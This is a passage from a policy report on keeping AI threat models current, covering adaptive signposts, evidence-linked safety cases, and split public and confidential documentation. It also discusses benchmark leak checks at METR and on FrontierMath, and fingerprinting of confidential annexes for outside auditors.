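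Their responses fit the three layers fairly well. A defensive action protects the policy without changing it, much as a new filter rule does. A corrective action adjusts the policy, as a new baseline year would. If the signposts show that the policy no longer works, officials reassess it from the start, which for a threat model means reopening the core.

Planners use the same approach for flood defences, where sea level is a good signpost because anyone can measure it without building anything dangerous. How much an AI model helps novices is much harder to measure, and the company doing the measuring is often the one that a response would burden. The method also covers only the assumptions that analysts thought to list. Analysts who had never considered AI agents would have set no signpost for them, so adaptive policies still need occasional reviews of the whole threat model.

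### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer could use one to link each claim in its threat model to the evidence behind it, so that it can trace a new finding directly to the claim affected.

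Suppose a developer claims that its model won't significantly help novices make a known weapon. This claim depends on three narrower ones: the filters cover all users, they stop most relevant requests, and the help that gets through isn't enough for novices to complete production. If a new trial shows that novices need less help with production than the developer thought, the third claim fails. The developer then has to repair that claim or strengthen the filters, but it doesn't have to retest whether the filters cover all users.

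Some claims could be updated almost automatically. If Anthropic had tied its assessment of filter coverage to a daily count of unfiltered conversations, it would probably have found the gap in its contractor filters much sooner, provided the count included contractors' conversations.

Anthropic's risk reports already resemble safety cases, but a fuller safety case would also list the findings that would defeat each claim. If a trial defeats a claim, however, the developer may add an assumption that restores the old conclusion. The developer can do this repeatedly, and each change may look reasonable on its own. Keeping every dated version would let a reviewer see that a conclusion had stayed the same after five arguments for it had failed, which is a good reason to doubt it.

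### A public core and a confidential annex

Publishing all of this would reveal too much. A list of the stages where models help most could guide an attacker, and test questions lose their value if models train on the answers. A developer could publish the core and the settings, and put the details and the sensitive parts of its reasoning in a confidential annex. The invented table at the start of this section shows that the public part can be informative without any technical content.

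METR already divides its tasks this way, with about 15% of them public. Most models have similar 50% horizons with or without the public tasks. But when METR excluded them, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop came from a few tasks that happened to suit the model. METR could make this comparison only because it also had private tasks.

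Epoch AI faced a similar question because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to much of it. On the easier problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those that Epoch AI had held back. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keeping part of a benchmark confidential makes it possible to check for leaks, but the check is often inconclusive when that part is small.

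Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch had published only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems, so outside mathematicians could not have found most of the errors. Some errors had been in the set for more than a year before the review. An annex on biological weapons would have even fewer readers. Outsiders could see that the public core covers novices, for example, but they could not check whether the test questions suit novices or whether the filter rules match the stages.

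A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of each version of the annex, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single word. An auditor who later gets access to the annex can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the version that was in force on a given date. The public changelog could also record when the annex changed, which layer was affected and whether bridge models got different results, without revealing the content.

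The fingerprint proves that nobody has rewritten the annex, but not that the annex is sound, so somebody outside the company still has to read it. Reviewers with access to both parts could compare them and publish a short opinion, as GAO did for DOE's classified threat. GAO could press for access because it worked for Congress. A reviewer chosen and paid by the company would have much less power to do so.
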